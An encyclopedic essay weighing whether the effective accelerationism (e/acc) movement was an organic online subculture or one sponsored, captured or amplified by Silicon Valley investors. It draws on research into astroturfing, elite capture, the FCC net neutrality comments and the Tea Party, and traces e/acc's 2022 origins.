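# Effective accelerationism: grassroots online movement or elite-sponsored one?

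## What effective accelerationism is and why its character is disputed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (supporters say "ee-ack"), is the view that people should develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with little regulation. The name also covers the loose movement that formed around this view on Twitter (now X). A few pseudonymous users introduced it in May 2022, and several prominent Silicon Valley investors took it up the following year. Writers on the subject have since disagreed about whether it was an online subculture that wealthy people happened to join or one that owed its visibility to them.

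The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Accelerationism is a body of theory most closely associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. It holds that intensifying capitalism and technology is the way out of their problems. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that aims to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. The founders of e/acc disliked EA and chose the name to mock it.

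### Claims and opponents

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper critical of effective accelerationism, lists four of the movement's main arguments: growth is the source of all good, no system runs a technological society better than free markets, human wants are unlimited, and intelligence and energy use should feed each other so that both grow without end.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, reached similar conclusions through a longer argument that starts from physics. They took from the physicist Jeremy England the idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They inferred that the universe probabilistically favours whatever captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it faster by spotting patterns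 that lead to resources. They described states and companies as competing "meta-organisms". Since markets direct resources to whatever is useful to civilisation, the two founders concluded that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its case against regulation on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, under which a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. It argues that rules that make companies and technologies more alike reduce this variance and so slow society's adaptation. It also argues that regulators' interventions are likely to fail because they rely on crude models of a chaotic system that regulators can only partly observe, and that the market should therefore be left to find uses for new technologies. The founders' use of both scientific ideas is open to question.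 Fisher's theorem is about natural selection, and the founders themselves extended it to firms and laws. England's theory is contested, as Dodds pointed out in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* in The Independent.

E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, the tenet that has most alarmed outsiders. Jezos and bayeslord expected that minds would have to move onto non-biological hardware to spread to the stars, and wanted people to work on that move directly.

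Many supporters never adopted the cosmology. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that e/acc meant solving the problems progress causes with more progress, here and now. But Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told Dodds that people building AI were carrying out the thermodynamic will of the universe. The founders could sound more moderate than their slogans. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Bayeslord protested that e/acc had nothing against work on aligning AI with human welfare and objected only to letting fear guide innovation.

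Supporters agreed more readily on who their opponents were: AI safety advocates, who study and warn of the dangers of developing AI too quickly; effective altruists, whose movement overlaps heavily with AI safety; and regulators who might act on either group's warnings. E/acc's derogatory terms are "doomer", for someone who fears an AI catastrophe, and "decel", short for decelerationist, for anyone who wants to slow AI down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand people signed it at the outset, and it gave the two sides a specific proposal to disagree about.

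The vocabulary affects how large e/acc appears. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, complained that most of the people e/acc called decels strongly favoured nearly every technology except unrestrained AI. If the only choice is between acceleration and its opposite, everyone who likes technology seems to belong to e/acc, including many who would reject its views on AI.

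### The tag in the profile

E/acc never had a membership list. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants people to have more children, looked for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations. There were parties, and Pandey organised a gathering of about 65 people, but people usually joined by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter name or biography.

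Anyone could adopt the e/acc label for free, without anyone's approval. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian recounts how he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc, found none, and adopted the label. The New Atlantis described the tag as a sign of solidarity. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, called it a badge of honour and compared it to the cartoon apes that founders had displayed during the cryptocurrency boom. Manas Saloi wrote in a 2024 blog post, *e/acc*, that "clout chasers" had co-opted the movement because changing a user name was easier than building something.

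A tag of this sort shows which side a person wanted to be seen on, but it is a poor guide to what they believed. Mowshowitz, who opposes e/acc, attributed to its founder the view that the death of all humans could be acceptable for the sake of progress, and reported surveys in which perhaps 15% of those who accepted the label endorsed that position. Some of his readers thought he had misread the founder, who writes of preserving consciousness and expects markets to keep AI benign. Even so, the survey figure suggests that most people with the tag held milder views than the doctrine critics attacked.

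### People and dates

Five people recur in every account of the movement.

- Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google, posted as "Beff Jezos" and founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up.
- Bayeslord, another founder, wrote the 2022 *Notes* with him and also used a pseudonym.
- Marc Andreessen is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm whose investments, as Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* noted, have included Facebook, Airbnb and Lyft.
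- Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups; in a reply that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) preserved, he called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan.
- Elon Musk, who leads the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in October 2022. He signed the letter asking for a pause in AI development, yet Verdon admired him, and Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported Verdon's praise of such billionaires as far-sighted allocators of capital.

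Beff Jezos announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. Early in 2023 Andreessen joined the founders in a Twitter Space, a live audio conversation, and by the end of the year he and Tan both had "e/acc" in their profiles. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of some 5,000 words that named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". The general press began covering e/acc that winter, and in December Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon.

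After that the label faded, though it is hard to say exactly when. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay, places the peak in the summer of 2024 and says the movement is now dead "for the most part" and rarely mentioned on Twitter. But Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, were still discussing its thermodynamic roots on a16z's own site in August 2025.

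### Four rival answers

People who have written about e/acc give, broadly, four answers to the question of what kind of thing it was.

1. It was an organic subculture. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of the conversation with Andreessen, bayeslord recalls talking to five, ten or perhaps twenty listeners at three or four in the morning, and then watching a joke label go viral because many people already held the beliefs it named.
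2. It was a front for investors. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc, like effective altruism, put a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old pursuit of wealth.
3. It began organically and better-placed people later took it over. The sequence of events that Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described fits this answer: bored tech workers gathered late at night in 2022, and the luminaries arrived some months afterwards.
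4. It was a small group that attention made to look large. Nobody need have paid or directed anyone for this to be true; it would have been enough for a few people with very large audiences, and then reporters, to keep mentioning it.

Some of these answers are compatible. The fourth is about size and the others are about origin and control, so e/acc could have been a genuine subculture of a few hundred people that its famous admirers made to look like thousands. Mike Solana, a technology writer who defended Verdon after the Forbes article, denied that e/acc was a movement at all and called it a funny meme in favour of technology. Mowshowitz replied that memes do not write manifestos, name enemies or put badges of loyalty in their biographies. That seems right about the founders and their most active followers, but less obviously right about someone who only added the tag.

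Sifted described the subculture as inspired by Andreessen, and specifically by his manifesto, but the manifesto came out seventeen months after the name. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* correctly describes Andreessen as formalising a position that already had a following among technology executives and Twitter posters. The dates rule out Sifted's version of the investor story, but they don't undermine White's charge, because she was writing about whose interests the philosophy serves and did not allege that anyone had secretly set it up. A front in the stronger sense would need an early sponsor who hid their involvement.

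According to the transcript of a public conversation in early 2023, Andreessen told the founders that he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist", then described his belief in faster growth and asked whether that counted. Verdon assured him that it did. Andreessen sounds more like someone considering whether another group's label fit him than a patron discussing a movement he sponsored, though a single public conversation cannot rule out private arrangements.

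### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters first because it affects how much public support e/acc can be said to have. Roose reported that by the end of 2023 officials in Washington were warning of its growing influence. Those officials were dealing with a constituency if thousands of engineers had come to the view unprompted, but with the opinions of a few people if most of the apparent support was repetition of what a few large accounts posted. Even a wholly spontaneous e/acc could still have been a small minority, since Dodds cited a poll in which 75% of Americans were concerned about existential risk from AI.

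The other question is whose interests e/acc represents. Andreessen leads a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, Tan leads an incubator that funds new ones, and Verdon leads a start-up that makes AI hardware. All three businesses would benefit from light regulation of AI. Andreessen has also pursued these interests in electoral politics. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz said they supported Donald Trump's campaign because of an agenda for "little tech". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) dismissed this explanation as cover for wanting access and power. But ordinary members had something to gain as well. Verdon said he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc was a balm for well-paid researchers whose work would automate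 other people's jobs. Investors and engineers may share an interest in e/acc, but that is not evidence that the investors organised the engineers.

The question matters especially for e/acc because its founders stressed the difference between order from below and control from above. In the same Twitter Space, Verdon described the conflict as a war of "top down vs bottoms up", with the decels on the side of control. Both sides of the wider AI debate have since accused each other of being bought. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined a newer wave of Twitter users who call AI safety a paid influence campaign, and argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of that wave. He also acknowledged that well-funded groups work hard to publicise the risks of AI.

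Whether e/acc is a grassroots or an elite-sponsored movement does not determine whether its ideas are right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* objects that e/acc would leave twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system, and that it neglects social innovation altogether. The strength of that objection does not depend on whether the person defending e/acc is an anonymous engineer or Andreessen.

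## How to tell a grassroots movement from a sponsored or captured one

To tell a grassroots movement from a sponsored or captured one, it is useful to ask who started it, who paid for it, whether the funders hid their role, and whose purposes it ended up serving. These questions work better than a strict definition of a grassroots movement as one that ordinary participants start and sustain without direction or money from a powerful sponsor. That definition excludes movements that hardly anyone would call fake. American civil rights organisations, for example, took a great deal of outside money in the 1960s, but people still marched for reasons of their own.

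### Astroturfing

In astroturfing, a sponsor organises or pays for a campaign but hides its role so that support looks spontaneous. There is also a legal trade in organising public support, which the sociologist Edward Walker studied in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) using interviews, surveys and public records. He told the political scientist Henry Farrell that its consultants mobilise mass support for other people's policy positions. Fortune 500 companies hire them to respond to regulation, protest or controversy, and some advocacy groups now outsource their organising to them. According to *Grassroots for Hire*, the trade grew out of a wave of new advocacy organisations that had professional staff, raised money by direct mail and often relied on powerful outside patrons. Consultants who had worked in citizen advocacy, lobbying or elections saw how well new communications technology turned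 citizens into lobbyists, and sold the technique to new clients. Companies buy it because they rarely have the staff or routines to produce mass activism themselves.

A company can hire such a consultant without astroturfing if it finds customers who agree with it, tells them who is asking, and puts its own name on the campaign. The resulting letters would be both sponsored and sincere. Walker found that deceptive campaigns often fail. In *The Industry Behind TurboTax's Astroturfing* (2014), a post about the tax-software company Intuit, he explained that journalists and advocacy groups are likely to expose a campaign that lacks transparency. His finding is limited, however, because a deception nobody discovered would not appear in anyone's data as a success.

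A sponsor can run social media accounts itself or hire people to run them. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. It examines a campaign by South Korea's secret service during a presidential election, a rare case in which researchers knew which accounts were involved and who had started the campaign.

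Their later work explains why such accounts can be detected. Whoever runs the campaign can't watch every hired worker closely, and the workers have no personal stake in the cause, so they have reason to do as little as possible. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One way to save effort is to post the same text from several accounts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) looked for this in every campaign in a large database of astroturfing published by Twitter. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had "co-tweeted" or "co-retweeted", which roughly means that they posted or retweeted the same message at the same time as another account in the group. A single account may look normal, so the same team's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019) advised looking for groups of suspicious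 accounts that follow, retweet and duplicate one another.

The method has two limits. First, the database held only campaigns that Twitter had caught, and careful operators may leave fewer traces, although the team thought Twitter had not itself been searching for co-tweeting. Second, hired and sincere accounts can be hard to tell apart, because the people running a campaign usually want real users to join in. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* describes such operations as mixtures of orchestrated and organic behaviour, in which state-backed accounts use hashtags and links to draw in existing users.

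### The net neutrality comments

The clearest large example of astroturfing took place in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC has to take public comments before it changes a rule, and it received more than 22 million, a record. After a years-long investigation into where they came from, the New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

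Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that Broadband for America, an industry group that lists AT&T and Comcast among its members, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents that the attorney general's office obtained, the campaign was meant to make it seem that there was "widespread grassroots support" for repeal, which would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover".

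According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six "lead generators", marketing companies that collect people's contact details, to find real people willing to comment in return for gift cards and similar prizes. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments on the Year of Vote* describes how the appeal to oppose net neutrality ran beside offers for discounted children's films and free trials of male enhancement products. The lead generators instead took names and addresses they already held and submitted comments on those people's behalf without asking them. One company used details stolen in a data breach, and one comment was submitted under the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

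Three of the companies agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. Three others settled for $615,000 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The broadband companies paid nothing. The attorney general's office criticised them for ignoring warning signs and concealing the industry's role. But it found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law.

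The campaign involved two deceptions. The industry chose to hide its sponsorship, and the contractors invented the participants, apparently without telling the industry. Even if the lead generators had collected millions of comments from real people who had agreed to send them, the campaign would still have been astroturfing, because nobody reading the comments at the FCC would have known who had paid to collect them.

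Fakery can also occur without a sponsor. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names in favour of net neutrality, nearly as many as the industry had bought. The attorney general's office never traced another 1.6 million on the same side. Someone who looked only at the comments would have seen two enormous, repetitive blocs and could easily have assumed that a rich organisation was behind each. Internal documents revealed the sponsor of one bloc, and it took a state law-enforcement office to get them.

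### Grievances, resources and patrons

Astroturfing is an extreme case, since most of the supposed participants in the FCC campaign did not take part. More often, the participants are real, and it is hard to tell what role outside help played in bringing them together.

In the 1960s and early 1970s, the most influential American theories held that movements arose from grievances: people suffered some deprivation, came to share a belief about its cause, and then acted. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this, partly because several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They proposed assuming that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement with grassroots support, if the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. On that assumption,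 discontent is too common to explain why one cause grows and another does not, but money, labour, facilities and legitimacy are scarce enough that they might. McCarthy and Zald even allowed that "issue entrepreneurs" sometimes create the grievance.

McCarthy and Zald's example was Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, had claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, began organising older people to demand Medicare only after the legislation had reached Congress. Older people did need the money for medical care, as McCarthy and Zald acknowledged, but actors already inside the political system organised them. A movement can therefore have both a real grievance and an outside organiser.

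McCarthy and Zald also distinguished between kinds of supporters. They defined a movement as a set of opinions in a population. "Adherents" hold those opinions, while "constituents" contribute time or money to an organisation that pursues them. "Conscience constituents" contribute without standing to gain themselves, like the northern white liberals who supported the southern civil rights movement. An investor who backs a campaign against rules on his own industry would not qualify. "Isolated constituents" never meet one another and know the cause mainly through the mail and the media. McCarthy and Zald expected their support to rise and fall with publicity and mood, much as spending on inessential goods does. They also expected organisations that relied on isolated constituents to spend heavily on advertising. Celebrities help in the same way as advertising, and McCarthy and Zald compared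 Jane Fonda's role in the peace movement to the football player Joe Namath's role in promoting pantyhose.

By this account an endorsement is a resource, because it lends legitimacy. But amplification, which is attention from people or systems with large audiences, differs from sponsorship, which is money, staff or organisation. A sponsor can attach conditions and withdraw support if the recipients ignore them. Someone who only mentions a cause to a million followers helps it but has much less influence over what it does next. McCarthy and Zald observed that most organisations cannot afford national advertising and so depend on persuading the media to cover them for free.

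McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial, and drew mainly on American organisations of the left. Later scholars disagreed about whose resources matter most. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* distinguishes a version of the theory that stresses outside elite sponsors, who bring finance and leadership, from one in which the grassroots supply the critical resources themselves. A University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list for sociology students, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, calls some of the 1977 hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others quite useful. McCarthy and Zald also wanted to know why anyone would give time or money to a movement when the benefits go to everybody. Online movements have a milder form of this problem. Where joining means adding a free tag to a profile, a movement may need few resources to gain members and many more to get anyone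 to notice them.

In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested the role of sponsors in the civil rights movement by comparing newspaper reports of protests and other events with figures for the money that the movement's organisations received. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, summarises the results. Protest came before outside funding, so patrons had not started the movement. The money went mostly to the more moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and made the movement's organisations more moderate. Funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

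Jenkins and Eckert called this effect "channelling", and it requires neither orders nor secrecy. If a foundation funds one group and ignores its rival, the funded group can hire staff and survive another year. Over time the movement's public face comes to resemble what the foundation preferred, even if no activist has changed his mind. Another study in the same slides, by Herbert Haines in 1984, suggests that militants can cause this unintentionally, since their disruption seems to have increased donations to moderates. But the evidence that patrons control movements is mixed. Some money went to known militants, apparently to help them, and funding did not seem to draw the movement away from its more militant Black Power agenda.

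### Elite capture

Patronage can change which of a movement's organisations prosper. Elite capture goes further, because better-placed people take over a group's resources, agenda or name and use them for their own ends. *On Uses and Abuses of Identity Politics* (2025) traces the idea to the study of developing countries, where researchers applied it to cases such as aid meant for a whole community that ended up controlled by its most prominent families. This kind of capture is comparatively easy to detect, because an auditor can compare the people the money was meant for with the people who have it.

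The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò extended the concept of elite capture from resources to ideas. *When Did the Ruling Class Get Woke?*, an interview in The Nation about his book *Elite Capture*, defines it as the ability of people with position and resources to hijack political projects "in principle or in effect". His main example is identity politics. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminist organisers in Boston, popularised the phrase "identity politics" in 1977 and used it to mean a basis for organising together against several kinds of oppression. By 2020, Amazon and Goldman Sachs were using the language of identity in corporate statements, but in Táíwò's view the underlying inequalities had not changed.

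Táíwò insists that capture is a way that systems behave, not a conspiracy theory. He expects more of it wherever the gap between elites and everyone else widens or the institutions that restrain elites weaken. *Power to the People*, a review in The Raven, explains that capture works through incentives, since elites don't need to change what people believe if they can change what people gain or lose by their actions. On this view, a movement can be captured without a villain or hidden payments, and its members may notice only that some ways of talking attract attention and jobs and others don't.

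Who counts as elite also depends on the setting. ArtReview's *How the Elite Captured Identity Politics* takes Táíwò's "elite" to mean the people who hold the most resources, power and authority in a society. In the interview, however, he follows the political scientist Jo Freeman in treating "elite" as a relationship between a smaller and a larger group in a particular context. A pseudonymous writer with 50,000 followers might be elite within an online subculture but unimportant in the industry it discusses.

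The concept of capture is hard to apply to a movement of well-paid professionals. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022) asks whether identity politics had belonged to elites all along. Elites can't capture a movement that was already theirs, so a claim of capture needs evidence that the movement once belonged to people with different aims. The Combahee Collective wrote a statement that can be compared with later identity politics. But if a movement's original members worked in the same industry as the supposed captors and wanted much the same policies, it is hard to say what was captured.

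### The Tea Party

The Tea Party, a conservative US protest movement that began in early 2009, soon after Barack Obama's election, combined nearly all of these things. *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Williamson, Skocpol and Coggin, 2011) described it as a new identity for conservative activists, funded by Republican business elites and reinforced by conservative media. Opponents often called it astroturf. But it also had many local groups, whose meetings took work to organise.

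Rafail and McCarthy (2023), in *Threat, Political Integration, and the Disappearance of Local Tea Party Groups*, used web crawlers and newspaper data to trace 3,587 local Tea Party chapters. In a companion chapter, *The Trajectory of the Tea Party Insurgency* (2023), they sampled 19,758 gatherings from 2009 to 2014 and estimated that turnout peaked at more than a million people on 15 April 2010. A lobbying firm cannot fabricate a crowd of that size, although it can fabricate that many signatures, as the FCC learned.

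According to Theda Skocpol's review of *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency* (2024), the main research groups agree that long-established conservative advocacy organisations encouraged the protests, offered early networking facilities and helped spread some versions of the rhetoric. These organisations did not command or fully coordinate the protests. They also failed to foresee the thousands of local groups and could not control them once they existed. The movement therefore had both sponsorship and amplification from near the beginning, but neither put the sponsors in charge of it.

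The researchers disagree about what the Tea Party wanted. National spokesmen, such as those at the advocacy group FreedomWorks, said it was about government spending and the Constitution. Rafail and McCarthy largely accept the economic account and trace the anger to the recession of 2008–2009. Skocpol replies that people who interviewed or surveyed participants found more concern about immigration, race and Obama himself. She finds it ironic that Rafail and McCarthy let national organisations define the movement's goals while agreeing that those organisations never had much control over it. The Tea Party's message suited its wealthy backers throughout if the national spokesmen represented it, but if the members' views did, the backers failed to impose theirs. Skocpol thinks the members' priorities eventually won the Republican Party over under Donald Trump, which would be close to the opposite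 of elite capture.

They also disagree about whether it lasted. More than 2,000 chapters were active in 2011 and 2012, but by the end of 2014 fewer than a tenth showed any activity. Rafail and McCarthy link the chapters' disappearance to the economic recovery. They link the earlier decline in protest to exhausted activists, a collapse in media attention after 2009 and a widespread belief that the tax authorities were targeting local groups. Skocpol thinks people stopped protesting because politicians had adopted their demands. Press attention had helped make the Tea Party famous, but it fell away after 2009, and chapter activity did not peak until 2011–2012. On either reading, local organisers kept the Tea Party going for at least two years after reporters began to lose interest.

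### Six observations

Sponsorship, amplification and capture can each occur without the others. Some patrons of the civil rights movement paid militants and let them remain militant, which is sponsorship without capture. The companies that adopted the language of identity in 2020 had not founded or funded the Combahee Collective, so that was capture without sponsorship. Unpaid press coverage can enlarge a cause that nobody has funded or taken over, which is amplification alone. A billionaire's praise for a movement therefore does not establish that he sponsored or captured it.

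Six observations help to decide among the four rival answers about e/acc.

| Observation | Organic subculture | Front for investors | Captured subculture | Small group, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted first? | Ordinary participants | The sponsor, or people it paid | Ordinary participants, with elites arriving later | A few enthusiasts; visible growth follows mentions by large accounts or the press |
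| Who paid? | Members, and not much | The sponsor, from the start | Members at first, perhaps backers later | Possibly nobody |
| Did backers hide their role? | No backers to hide | Yes | Not necessarily; open support may serve them better | No reason to |
| Did accounts coordinate? | Only as friends and fans do | Probably, with duplicate posts at the same time | No need to | No need to; many accounts repeat a few large ones |
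| Did the message drift towards the backers' interests? | No | No, because it suited them from the start | Yes, after they arrived | No clear expectation |
| Did activity outlast their support? | Yes, unless members tired of it | No | The name may survive while early members leave | A small core stays and the apparent crowd goes |

A movement that existed before its sponsors got involved is probably not a front, and this timing is the best evidence against one unless an early sponsor hid his role. It can't distinguish an organic subculture from a captured one, because both start the same way.

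A hidden payment would be nearly decisive evidence of sponsorship, but failing to find one means much less unless someone with subpoena powers like the New York attorney general's has looked. Even a confirmed absence of payments would rule out only a front, because a movement of profile tags and late-night conversations needs hardly any money. Duplicate posts from dozens of accounts would suggest a paid campaign, though enthusiasts who agree to spread a slogan on the same evening produce something similar. A lack of duplicates is also weak evidence against sponsorship, since a sponsor could pay five talented writers to use their own words.

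A change in a movement's message is the main sign of capture, but it is the hardest of the six signs to interpret when members and backers share an industry. The founders of e/acc opposed AI regulation in 2022, before any prominent investor had joined them, so investors had no need to change the movement's message on regulation. That message would stay the same in an organic subculture or a front, and might in a captured movement too. It would be more revealing if e/acc narrowed from a philosophy about the future of intelligence to a position on particular bills. It would also matter whose message had changed, because the Tea Party's national spokesmen and its local members described different movements at the same time.

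A front should collapse when its sponsor leaves, so activity that continues afterward is evidence that a movement is genuine. Decline is weaker evidence of a front, because genuine movements collapse too. The Tea Party lost nine-tenths of its chapters, but that does not show that its million protesters were hired. An observer also has to decide in advance whether survival means holding meetings, using the name or influencing a party, since Rafail and McCarthy reached the opposite verdict from Skocpol on largely the same events.

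None of the six directly measures size, which is the main difference between an organic subculture and a small group that attention has made look larger. Both start with volunteers, cost little, operate openly and need no coordination. Telling them apart requires counting the people who took part, independently of how often they were mentioned. Raw totals can be badly wrong. For example, about 16 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received came from one trade group's contractors and one student.

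## How e/acc began in 2022

The earliest public traces of e/acc date from 31 May 2022, when a few pseudonymous Twitter users announced it and one of them published a newsletter explaining it. The founders say it grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter that hardly anyone heard. Posts from the time support much of that story, though they show a slower start than the founders remember.

### The older "/acc" circles

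The founders took the word "accelerationism" and the form of their name from an existing scene. According to 421's *A Guide to Understanding Accelerationism, the Ideology of the Apocalypse*, the theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word as a criticism of Nick Land and his followers, and the left-wing writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted it as a positive label in a 2013 manifesto. Writing in e-flux in 2025, Noys recalled a brief age of manifestos and anti-manifestos.

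Supporters on blogs, Twitter and the forum 4chan then split into factions, each with its own prefix. R/acc, the right-wing faction, followed Land in expecting capital to turn into artificial intelligence and nothing human to survive. L/acc wanted to seize technology for a society after capitalism. U/acc, for "unconditional", held that nobody could steer the process in either direction, and z/acc, for "zero", expected it to end in ruin. Xenogothic's *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends* (2020) describes 2018 as an exciting time, when u/acc and a gender-focused variant, g/acc, were taking shape on blogs and in an obscure part of Twitter. Anyone who had followed these disputes would have seen "e/acc" as another faction.

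E/acc seems to have inherited little else from them. The older scene consisted largely of philosophers, critics and academics, and neither Verdon nor bayeslord mentions it when explaining how they met. The doctrines also differ. 421 argues that accelerationist philosophy never told anyone to speed anything up, because it treats acceleration as a condition people already live in. Land's own advice in 2013 was to "do nothing", as Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) recounts, whereas e/acc told its readers to build things.

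By 2022 the word "accelerationism" also had a bad reputation. White supremacists used it for a strategy of provoking social conflict, and many people first heard it in coverage of the 2019 massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In January 2023, seven months after e/acc's launch, Xenogothic wrote that the once lively philosophical scene had "dried up completely", so the founders of e/acc probably had to find their own audience.

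### From late-night talk to a newsletter

In two Twitter Spaces in March 2023, the founders described the months before the announcement. Andreessen took part in the first, which diyhpl.us transcribed. In it, Verdon said he had created anonymous accounts, started spending time in Spaces and met bayeslord and a few others there. They talked about the meaning of life and the direction of civilisation, and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates.

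Bayeslord remembered a more political motive. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" discussed technologies that could destroy civilisation. Bayeslord read the philosopher's paper as recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. He said this began to seem realistic to him after Covid and as Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes, gained political influence. He and Verdon discussed the paper "last January", which seems from context to mean January 2022. If so, their fear of AI regulation came before the first e/acc text and almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

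Twitter only began testing Spaces in late 2020, so The New Atlantis is wrong to date the group's late-night Spaces to the early days of the pandemic, though some of the friendships may well go back that far. Bayeslord said the group worked out its shared beliefs over "a month or two" and then gave them a joke label. In the second March conversation, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, he told the musician Grimes that someone had taken notes on what the group was saying to five people at two in the morning and posted them on Substack, a newsletter platform.

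Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* links to posts from the time. On 31 May and 1 June 2022, the Twitter accounts Beff Jezos, creatine_cycle and zestular took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". Also on 31 May, zestular, under the name "swarthy", published a Substack newsletter that defined effective accelerationism at length and rejected as "misconceptions" the ideas that it was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism. In an announcement quoted by The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited people to join.

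Verdon thought "Zesty" had coined the name to troll effective altruists. Zesty is presumably zestular, so the same person seems to have coined the name and written the first text. Zestular had stopped posting by March 2023, and when Verdon mentioned him in front of Andreessen, someone said he was "lost to the wind". Verdon and bayeslord were still there to explain e/acc when famous people began asking about it.

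Sources disagree about whether this first newsletter had one author or four. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published less than six weeks later, refers readers to "the original post by Swarthy", and Know Your Meme names nobody else. Beff Jezos had no obvious reason to give away credit he could have claimed, so a single author is better supported. The number four may come from adding bayeslord to the three accounts that announced the philosophy, and it would be a fair count of the people whose conversation went into the newsletter. Verdon told Grimes that e/acc began as "just us writing down some thoughts", and bayeslord said in the same conversation that "someone" took the notes.

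### The text of July 2022

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022, describes itself as quickly assembled notes on the thinking behind the philosophy. It is the fullest statement of what e/acc stood for before any prominent investor took it up, so later versions of e/acc can be compared with it.

"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" starts from the physics of energy capture and the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. It concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and hasten the "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which technology and markets are supposedly heading.

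The notes treat consciousness as appearing once an intelligence passes a certain scale. They also predict that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones, which would be clever but experience nothing, in evolution. E/acc's indifference to biological bodies depends heavily on these two claims, because a future of machines might count as a continuation of what people value if the machines were conscious, but would be hard to tell from extinction if they weren't. The notes give no evidence for either claim.

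Beff Jezos and bayeslord also rejected transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, as a sole moral aim. They compared its attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and argued that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared what might branch off from them. The notes attribute the wish to move consciousness onto non-biological hardware only to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)".

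They argued that a central government would fail even if it could observe everything, because it would have to rely on models that people can put into words, and society is too complex for such models. They added that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top affects everything below. In a closing note, they said they were excited about "network states", new societies with different rules that would compete for members and capital until the workable ones emerged.

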